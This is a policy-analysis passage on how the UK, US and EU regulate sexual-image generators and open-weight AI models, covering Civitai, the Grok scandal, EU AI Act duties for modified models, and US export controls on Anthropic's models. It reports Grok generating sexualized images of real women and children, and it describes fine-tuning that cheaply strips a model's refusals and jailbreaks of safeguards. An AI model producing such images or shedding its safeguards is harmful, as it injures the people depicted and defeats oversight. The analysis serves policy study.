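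The Act treats hosts more leniently. A site that stores a user's file does not commit the offense if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out. A model-sharing site can therefore avoid this charge without inspecting every upload, but it can't ignore a report.

Researchers have a possible exemption too. Ministers can authorize organizations to possess these models for testing, an exception that Meta's Llama 4 policy lacks.

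Parliament passed the Act in April 2026, but in July the official text still marked this offense as not in force, with no starting date.

Since February 6, 2026, under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, it has been a separate crime in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. This applies even if the image never leaves the user's computer. The 2026 Act adds offenses for making or supplying "nudification" tools, which make a clothed person appear naked, and in October the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on these offenses.

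### The United States: publishing and possessing

The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, focuses on publication. It criminalizes knowingly publishing an intimate image of an identifiable person, including a realistic fake, without that person's consent. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the image shows an adult and three years if it shows a minor. These penalties took effect immediately.

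Platforms had another year to prepare, until May 19, 2026. Sites and apps that mainly carry users' content must now remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforces the deadline. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) reports that the UK's 2026 Act also gives platforms 48 hours.

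The Take It Down Act does not prohibit making an image privately or publishing a model that can make one. A victim can get an image removed without anyone knowing which model produced it, but the person who made the image keeps the model and can make another.

Older federal law covers making, sending and possessing obscene images of children, even when no real child appears in them. A federal appeals court limited the possession offense on August 25, 2026. *United States v. Anderegg* (Lee, 2026) describes the government's allegations that a Wisconsin man used Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to make hundreds of sexual images of children who did not exist, and sent some to a minor through Instagram. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing the images, and with sending them to a minor.

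The court upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that people may possess obscene material at home. It later made an exception for abuse images of real children, but in 2002 it rejected arguments for extending the ban to "virtual" ones. The government conceded that the images charged here did not show a real child. Judge Lee, who wrote the opinion, had concerns about applying these precedents to current technology but considered the court bound by them. The other three charges still stand.

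This ruling covers only the private possession of images that depict no real child, and it leaves the charge for making them in place. Still, even this widely supported limit has a constitutional gap inside the home. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, wants the Supreme Court to clarify the law. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, notes that the UK has no constitutional equivalent of the rule that protected the defendant. Someone in the UK could go to prison for possessing the same images.

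The case also shows how police can find out about a model running on a private computer. Meta, which owns Instagram, noticed the images in a direct message and reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for such reports. Meta could report the images only because the sender had shared them on Instagram. In the message history, he had also explained that he used Stable Diffusion.

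### The EU ban and what excuses a provider

The European Union holds companies that supply AI systems responsible, as well as some of their users. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, to ban systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban covers selling or supplying such a system, putting it into service, and using it.

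The European Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include this ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each added a version in March 2026. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Under the AI Act's existing penalties, a company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

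A provider, meaning the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, breaks the ban if it supplies a system intended to make the forbidden material. It also breaks the ban if it supplies a system for which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without taking reasonable and adequate steps to prevent that outcome. A company can therefore break the ban with a general-purpose image generator that it never intended for this use.

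The European Union lists measures that could count as adequate, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and pictures, restricting use, detecting abuse, and acting on reports. The measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden output or make it sufficiently unlikely. If a system is intended for intimate images of real people, its provider must also have a reliable way to collect and prove their consent.

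The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its rules, but not those that fall under its bans. A provider must plan for people getting around its safeguards "without significant technical modification", but its duties to respond to later misuse depend partly on how it released the system. A company can be expected to monitor use of a model it hosts, but not of one whose weights it has published.

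If a company cleans its training data and trains its model to refuse before publishing the weights, it would probably not be responsible for abuse images made by someone who then retrained the model extensively. Its defense would be weaker if its only safeguard were a separate filter that users could leave off, as with Stable Diffusion in 2022. A developer planning a similar release in Europe now has a reason to put more of the protection into the weights.

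It is less clear whether the ban applies when a developer publishes only a file of weights. The ban covers AI systems, and under the AI Act a model is just one component of a system, which also needs others, such as a user interface. The amending law gives open-source release as an example of how a system can be distributed, so legislators evidently expected to cover some open-source releases. The AI Act's separate duties on developers of general-purpose models do not settle whether weights published alone are covered. Regulators or courts may have to decide.

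The ban applies to users only if they intend to generate the forbidden material. A designer who uses a poorly protected image generator for advertisements does not break the ban if the system accidentally produces an illegal picture. The AI Act also does not regulate people who use AI for purely personal, nonprofessional purposes. National criminal law therefore determines whether someone can be prosecuted for making abuse images at home with a downloaded model, and IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that AI-generated abuse images are not illegal in every member state. A proposed EU directive would make producing and distributing them a crime throughout the Union.

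The personal exemption also affects people who share models. Under the AI Act, putting a system on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. A hobbyist who uploads an altered model might not be doing this. The UK offense, once in force, would still cover a hobbyist in Britain who had adapted the model to make child abuse images.

### Civitai and the payment companies

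Before most of these laws applied, payment companies forced a change at Civitai, a popular American site for sharing image models. Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, but it hosted many models that reproduced the faces and bodies of particular people. Users could download these models and make the prohibited images elsewhere. Most of the models in the Oxford count came from Civitai.

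In May 2025 Civitai's card payment processor stopped serving it because of the sexual content on the site, even though Civitai had tightened its rules the month before. On May 23 Civitai banned all models and images depicting real people, sexual or not. It said potential new payment partners required the change, and it also cited the Take It Down Act and the EU AI Act.

Civitai needed income, and few companies could process its payments, so the payment companies had more power over the site than any of the model developers did. They did not need access to the weights or to know who used the models. They could also act faster than a legislature, and against models that the Take It Down Act did not cover.

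However, no public body chose the rule that Civitai adopted. Under it, Civitai removed models for making harmless pictures of actors along with ones for making sexual fakes, and the people affected had no court or regulator to appeal to. The payment companies were protecting their own businesses, and the same pressure could work against lawful content that many people value.

In July 2025 the technology site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The ban still made these models harder to find for people who knew only Civitai.

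### The Grok scandal

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. Grok published the edited pictures, some of which showed children, in its public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

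Because xAI ran Grok's image generator on its own servers, it could have stopped Grok from making these images at any time. On January 9, 2026, it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. The British government criticized the change for turning an unlawful feature into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days. The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on January 12, and California's attorney general opened another on January 14. That same day, X announced that it would stop all users, including paying subscribers, from using Grok to edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

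The service changed about three weeks after the trend began, and within days of the first national blocks. The governments could put pressure on xAI and X by blocking the service or fining the companies, and UK ministers said publicly that they would support Ofcom if it sought a court order against X. The same pressure on Stability AI could not have changed the copies of Stable Diffusion on people's computers.

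Hosting Grok let xAI enforce the limit but did not ensure that the company would do so well. Reuters reporters who tested Grok later in January found that it still produced sexualized images of people, sometimes after they had told it that the person did not consent.

### Arrests, counts and private use

Police have arrested people for making abuse images with AI, and have often found them because they shared or sold the images. In October 2024 a British court sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison for offenses that included using AI-assisted software to turn photographs of real children into abuse images. He had sold images in online chatrooms, where an undercover officer contacted him. In February 2025 Europol, the EU's police agency, announced that police had identified 273 suspects and arrested 25 in an operation against a group that distributed AI-generated abuse images. The main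 suspect, a Danish man, ran a website that charged for access.

These cases show that criminal law can be applied to people who use models outside any company's control, but they don't show how many others it deters. The newest laws have not yet produced evidence of their effect. The EU ban has applied only since December 2, and the UK offense covering the models still had no start date in July.

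IWF analysts identified 8,029 criminal AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Video accounted for the whole increase, rising from 13 to 3,443. These totals imply that still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,500. The analysts suspect that offenders moved from images to video after developers released several open-source video models in 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that still images then rose again, with the IWF finding 6,310 in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

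More children are also asking for help. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives figures from Report Remove, a service children can use to ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of the images may have been made with ordinary editing software, and children may also have become more aware of the service.

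None of these figures measures how many images people make. The IWF's total depends on where its analysts look and what the public reports, and a single web page can contain thousands of images. American figures are even harder to interpret. NCMEC received more than a million reports connected with AI in 2025, but Bloomberg found that the vast majority came from Amazon, which had been checking material it collected to train its own models. Those reports concerned suspected abuse images in that material, not images made with AI.

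Private use is largely missing from all these counts. A person who makes images on a home computer and never shares them sends nothing through Instagram or any other service that could report it. The total could therefore fall because people were making fewer images or because they were sharing them more carefully. It could also rise because analysts had improved their methods. The counts usually don't include which model produced an image, so they can't be used to separate the harm done with downloaded models from that done with hosted ones.

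Police can still find private images when they search a device, but the quickest methods work poorly on new ones. Under the 2026 Act, UK border officers can require travelers to unlock their phones or laptops if they reasonably suspect them of carrying abuse images. A scan then takes about 15 seconds, but according to the factsheet it detects only images already in a national police database, so it would miss a newly generated one. If officers have other grounds to seize the computer, a full forensic search could still find the image and the model that made it.

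## The EU AI Act: who answers for a modified model

In addition to the EU's ban on sexual image generators, the AI Act sets broader duties for anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including developers who publish the weights. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, passed the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and national governments approved it that May.

The rules for general-purpose models require developers to document their models and, for the most advanced ones, to assess and reduce serious risks. The rules don't list things that a model may never do, so a limit on weapons instructions would depend on how a developer manages serious risks.

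A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. As a rough test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two numbers) and it can generate language or make images or video from text. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

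### The basic duties

The duties fall on the model's provider, usually its developer, even if the provider is based outside the EU or gives the model away for free. Uploading a model to a public download site counts as placing it on the market. The developer who uploads it is the provider, so Hugging Face does not take on Meta's duties by hosting Llama.

*Article 53*, the European Commission's online text of this part of the law, requires a provider to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

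Free and open-source releases are exempt from both kinds of documentation and from appointing a representative. Their developers still need the copyright policy and the training summary, because publishing weights reveals little about the training data. None of these basic duties requires a developer to train a model to refuse anything or to make refusals hard to remove.

### Which licenses qualify

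A model qualifies for the exemption only if its license lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute it without paying. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. According to the European Commission, a license does not qualify if it allows only research or noncommercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires users above a certain size to get a separate license.

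Apache 2.0, which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss, should qualify. The Llama 2 license would not, because it required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. Kimi K3's license would also fail, because it requires a separate agreement for companies that earn more than a certain amount from selling access to the model.

The guidelines are less clear about how a list of forbidden uses affects the exemption. One paragraph allows hardly any restrictions on use beyond requiring users to credit the developer and share modified versions on similar terms. A later paragraph accepts safety terms that "reasonably restrict" uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular users. A ban on making chemical weapons would probably be allowed. Meta's ban on military use might be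 harder to defend because Meta made an exception for American agencies and their contractors.

A developer can therefore write some publicly chosen limits into an open license and perhaps keep the exemption. Like Meta, the developer would still have to find people who break the terms and take them to court.

### Models that pose systemic risk

A developer loses the exemption if its model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

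A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, which may be before training begins. The provider can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model from classification. Classification therefore depends on what the model can do, regardless of its refusals, which is sensible for open-weight models because their refusals are easy to remove.

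One method in the guidelines estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. OpenAI reported using 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s for the larger gpt-oss model. In an example with the same chip, the Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilization. On those assumptions, training the model took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over a third of the threshold. The true total could be higher, because the Commission also counts some other computing, such as generating private training data.

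So gpt-oss probably falls outside the presumption, even though OpenAI's altered version roughly matched o3 in external biology tests. Other open-weight models exceed the threshold. Meta reports that training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

The Commission also expects the level of capability that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time, so a provider might later argue that a model doesn't qualify even though it is as dangerous as one that qualifies today. OpenAI and Moonshot made similar comparisons with existing models when deciding what to release.

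### When a modifier becomes the provider

Someone who modifies another developer's model can become the provider of the new version, but in the European Commission's view only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

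To apply the test, the modifier has to estimate the compute used in fine-tuning. A common approximation is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens, because each token requires about two operations per weight to process and four more to calculate how the weights should change. The Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use every weight for every token. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so for those models it makes sense to count only the weights in use.

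Suppose somebody removes the refusals from a systemic-risk model with 50 billion active weights by fine-tuning it on 1 million tokens:

6 × 50 billion × 1 million = 3 × 10¹⁷ operations

If the original compute is unknown, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about 11 million times higher. To reach it, the person would have to train the model on about 11 trillion tokens, which is comparable to pre-training a large model.

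Even an unusually long attack would fall far short of the one-third threshold. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on more than 1,800 times as many tokens as they later used to attack them. Those models were too small to count as general-purpose under the Commission's test, but the ratio still illustrates how large the gap can be.

The Commission set a high threshold to protect ordinary businesses. Many European companies adapt existing models, and a spokesperson quoted by The Stack argued that companies making small modifications should not take on all of a provider's obligations. The Commission acknowledges that few current modifications meet the threshold and expects the number to grow.

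Compute is a reasonable measure of how much new material someone has taught a model, but a poor measure of what they have removed. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, reports cases in which fine-tuning an open-weight model on a fairly small dataset quickly and materially changed its capabilities. Removing refusals takes even less data, as the ten-example attack on Llama 2 showed.

People who strip a model's limits can expect not to take on a provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the one-third compute threshold. That threshold is only an indicator, so one could still argue that someone who removes a dangerous model's refusals becomes a provider because the change significantly affects the model's systemic risk, however little computing it takes.

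Other laws still apply to them. They can be prosecuted for using the model in a cyberattack, and the ban on sexual image generators may apply if they supply a system for making such images. Since August 2, 2026, businesses supplying chatbots have had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). This includes companies that build chatbots on "uncensored" models, but they can comply without restoring the refusals.

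A modifier that passes the threshold must document only the changes and the new training data. If the model is a systemic-risk model, the modifier must also notify the Commission, assess the systemic risk and reduce it.

### What the original developer owes

Because most modifiers do not become providers, the original developer's duties matter more. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them (including against attacks), assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The European Commission expects providers to keep assessing and reducing risks throughout a model's life, including after release.

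The Act does not say how far these duties extend to copies that other people have changed, but the Commission's reasoning for the one-third test offers some guidance. The Commission makes large-scale modifiers responsible partly because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a large change will affect systemic risk. This suggests that the original provider should plan for smaller changes that it can foresee. After years of published experiments, any developer can foresee that someone will remove its model's refusals.

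The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025, is more specific. Signing is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter calls for signatories to have safeguards that suit the way they release the model and are robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning. It lists data filtering and refusal training as options, and also suggests introducing access in stages, which can mean not publishing the weights at first.

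Signatories must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before they put the model on the market. If a developer knows that someone can remove the model's refusals in minutes, it can hardly count on them when it publishes the weights. It would have to show that the model is acceptably safe without them, much as OpenAI tried to do for gpt-oss.

The chapter requires signatories to consider four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation here covers using persuasion or personalized targeting to influence large populations or people who make important decisions. It might include a campaign that sent a tailored letter to every voter in a country, but not the single letter to John that OpenAI's rule also forbids. The chapter gives developers even less reason to protect a public choice about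 tone or erotica from fine-tuning.

Some of the chapter's safeguards end when the model is released. Signatories must protect the weights from theft only until they publish them, because after that the weights are public. They must still watch for new risks after the release.

### California's attempt to cover derivatives

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill introduced by state senator Scott Wiener that directly addressed modified copies. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered their "derivatives", which included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with fewer than 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

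Before releasing a model, its developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical weapon and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would have been barred from releasing the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable such a harm.

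If someone had fine-tuned such a model with 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, the result would have counted as a derivative, and the original developer would have kept the duty of care. The EU rules treat the modifier in much the same way, but they don't explicitly state the original developer's responsibility for the altered copy. It has to be inferred from general duties and a voluntary code.

SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down only the copies and derivatives of a model that they controlled, not files they had given away. The duty of care was more contentious. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that developers could not predict every use of their models and that the bill would harm open-source work.

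Supporters could answer that reasonable care does not require perfect foresight. A developer can fine-tune its own model before release to see what an attacker would get. But if the result is dangerous and no available safeguard survives retraining, reasonable care may require keeping the weights private. For such models, the duty would in effect have banned open release, which some supporters would have considered the right outcome.

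Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, for a different reason. He objected that rules aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. The EU's compute threshold has the same weakness, although the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk.

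### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025, including DeepSeek's R1 and Llama 4, have until August 2, 2027 to comply. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after the cutoff, so it does not get the extension.

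*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can demand documents and information. It can evaluate a model through an API or its source code, and appoint outside experts to help. Finally, it can request changes, including limits on the model's availability. If a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding.

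Technical talks with companies remain the European Commission's "first tool of choice", with formal powers available if the talks fail (*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*). Limited staffing may be another reason for caution. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that would use these powers has 36 people. Christoph cites a recommendation for at least 160 by 2030.

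The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about their extra duties.

According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarizes a report by the news outlet Euractiv, the Commission asked selected developers how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. A publisher of weights would have much less to report about monitoring than a company that hosts its model, which can answer from its own records.

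These requests are not findings that anyone broke the rules. By early December, the Commission had not publicly announced any fines or recalls under its new powers.

### Recalling a file

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply with the request.

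For a hosted model, the provider can switch off access in the EU. For an open-weight model, it can delete its official download page, stop offering the model through its own app and API, and ask other sites and cloud companies to remove their copies. It can also warn businesses that use the model. This would probably have a considerable effect, since many companies would not want to build a product on a model that the EU had recalled.

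An order under Article 93 would not remove copies people had already saved. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as a measure to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use, but a publisher of weights cannot do any of these to a copy on someone else's laptop. Article 93 also covers only providers. A person who downloaded the model, even one who stripped its refusals, is usually not a provider, so the Commission could not use the article to order them to delete it.

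The timing of a recall therefore matters. The Commission can ask for information and start talks while a developer is still training a model, when a decision to restrict it could still prevent any copies from being distributed.

### Chinese developers

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so the reach of the rules depends partly on whether Chinese companies cooperate. The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, published in August 2025, included no Chinese companies, and none appears to have joined since. Meta has not signed either. Christoph expects companies that haven't signed to face closer scrutiny.

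It is not publicly known whether the AI Office has questioned a Chinese developer. The Commission did not name the companies that received its requests. Euractiv approached four American companies and the French company Mistral, but none had replied when it published its report.

At least one Chinese developer, Tencent, has excluded the EU by license. Its terms for Hunyuan-A13B, an open-weight model from June 2025, do not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea, so people there have no permission to use it. A license term doesn't stop anyone from copying the file, but it can change who is responsible for the model under the Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer releases a model outside the EU and clearly excludes EU use, a company that builds it into a product for the EU market anyway becomes the model's provider. That company could then have to summarize the model's training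 data, which it has never seen.

In January 2025, Italy's data protection regulator ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. The order, based on privacy law, restricted DeepSeek's hosted service but did not remove R1's weights from download sites.

The AI Act's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). They are likely to work best on companies with business to lose there, such as a developer that sells API access to European customers. A developer that only publishes weights may have no European revenue, and it need not appoint a representative in the EU if its model has a qualifying license and falls below the systemic-risk threshold.

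## The United States in 2026: a hosted model withdrawn, open weights beyond recall

While the European Commission was still waiting for its enforcement powers, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable AI models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a license to give foreigners access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide. A month later the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and American officials discussed how to keep American companies from using it. Anthropic could turn off its models because it hosted them, but nobody could turn off K3 after Moonshot published its weights on July 27.

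### US policy before 2026

In October 2023, President Biden ordered a study of AI models with widely available weights. The job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, which asked for public comments the following February. One reply came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In that reply, *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Withers (2024) suggested that rising costs and secrecy might make open models take longer to catch up with closed ones.

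In July 2024, NTIA reported that there was too little evidence to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It assessed the risk that open models added beyond that of closed models and other existing technology, and advised the government to keep gathering evidence so that it could act if the risk grew.

The first US export control on model weights, issued in January 2025, exempted open models. It required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A foreign army can download an open model more easily than it can steal a closed one, but export licensing depends on checking who will receive something, and a publisher of weights doesn't choose the recipients. To control open models, the government would have had to restrict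 publication itself.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Its AI Action Plan that July encouraged American companies to release open models.

### The June directive

Officials sent the directive to Anthropic in a letter issued under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They cited a possible jailbreak of the models' cybersecurity safeguards, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The United States had previously applied export controls to the chips used to train AI, but never to an AI model in use.

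The order covered all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and, as *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) points out, Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for Americans too.

The Commerce Department later let Anthropic restore access for specific trusted partners, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. Both models were unavailable to the general public for 18 days, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. The administration lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

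The order's legal basis was doubtful. US rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, but somebody who chats with Fable 5 never sees its weights. An essay in the Harvard Law Review notes that the Commerce Department had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and that seeing an item briefly does not necessarily count as a release. The rules apply more clearly to Anthropic employees who work with the weights directly. Mayer Brown warned that if the department can regulate remote access this way, it could also regulate many other cloud products, such as tools that look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disabled the models without waiting for a court to rule on the question.

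The day after the directive, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive license and advertised it as a model businesses anywhere could download and run. In the July tests by UK AISI and CAISI, GLM-5.2 was far behind the leading American models at hacking, the ability that worried the Commerce Department. A foreign hacker who lost Fable 5 in June could switch to a weaker model. Some critics concluded that the controls failed because comparable models remained available, which is probably too strong a conclusion about hacking. For ordinary office work or programming, GLM-5.2 may have been good enough.

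### What officials considered doing about Kimi K3

CEPA's *AI Confusion* reports that Kimi K3 cost half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and was not far behind it in capability, and that startups in the United States and Europe were already moving to Chinese models when Kimi K3 appeared.

According to Lawfare, the administration considered putting Moonshot on the Entity List, which would require licenses for American exports to the company, or issuing an executive order making US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table". Some officials reportedly wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models at all. Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a broader bill in January 2025 that would prohibit importing AI technology from China.

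None of these measures would have done to K3 what the June letter did to Fable 5. An Entity List designation could make it harder for Moonshot to buy chips for its next model, but K3 would keep working. The other proposals targeted American businesses that hosted or used K3.

Supporters of restrictions had evidence for their position. CNAS (2026) cites CAISI's finding that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. It adds that Chinese developers smuggle American-designed chips, copy abilities from American models, and take business from American developers of open models. A ban on use by American companies would help much more with the lost business than with hacking and scams, because a scammer abroad could still use the DeepSeek model.

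The administration does not appear to have adopted any of these measures by early December.

### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

On July 24, Microsoft and other technology companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Willison (2026) counts 235 signatories in *Open letters about AI development*. The letter does not mention China or Kimi K3.

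The signatories argued that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying the highest prices for every task. They said open models create competition among developers, cloud companies and chip makers. They also stressed that a company that holds the weights can keep its data to itself, adapt the model to its work, and avoid depending on a single supplier. The June shutdown was an example of the risk of such dependence, though the letter does not mention it.

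Their argument about safety is more contentious. The signatories acknowledged that developers lose control of weights once they release them. But they argued that closed models can also fail or leak in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. In their view, if many people can examine a model, they can find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, as programmers have done with open-source software. They also argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

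The comparison with software only partly works, because a fix for a web browser protects the person who installs it, while a hacker has no reason to install a safer model. Open weights help researchers discover such problems, and much of the research on tamper resistance depended on them, but this mainly benefits later models.

Anthropic did not sign. On July 27 it published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main worry was that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He argued that it would not matter whether such a model had open weights, since the most dangerous one might be kept secret and given only to an army.

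Amodei's second worry was that people might misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open weights could add to this risk, partly because nobody can withdraw them after release. But Amodei thought banning American businesses from using them would not reduce the risk, since attackers "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

Amodei asked for three other measures. He wanted the United States to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and stop smuggling. He wanted it to act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's stronger model and so needs fewer chips to catch up. He also wanted safety testing to be mandatory before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

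Despite their public quarrel, both sides opposed a ban and wanted targeted rules against the unlawful copying of closed models, though the signatories also defended distillation as a common and legitimate technique. The two sides disagreed about whether openness favors defenders. Amodei thought it might well favor attackers, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine would take years to develop and distribute.

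Mandatory testing could also limit open release. If a hosted model fails a test, its developer can add a filter, but a developer that wants to publish weights would have to change the model or keep it private. For some models, a test would therefore amount to a ban on publication. Amodei thought methods such as modular training might let more open models pass. He also wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's cooperation.

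Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the company's absence from the letter led critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, to accuse it of using safety concerns to defend its business model. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, which compete with cheap open ones, and limits on chips and distillation would slow some of those competitors. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but denied that this had ever been the goal. The testing requirement would apply to Anthropic too, though a large company could bear the cost more easily than a small one. Amodei wanted to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

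The signatories had commercial interests as well. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to anyone who wants to run a model. Amazon, Microsoft and Together AI rent out computers for running models, Hugging Face distributes models, and Meta and Mistral publish their own. Perplexity had built R1 1776 on a Chinese model. Google and OpenAI, which earn most of their AI income from closed models, did not sign at first but added their names over the weekend after the letter appeared.

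### Where control remains after publication

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but only at the right chokepoints, meaning places that many users depend on and that a government can regulate. The main candidates are chips, cloud hosting, download sites and corporate users.

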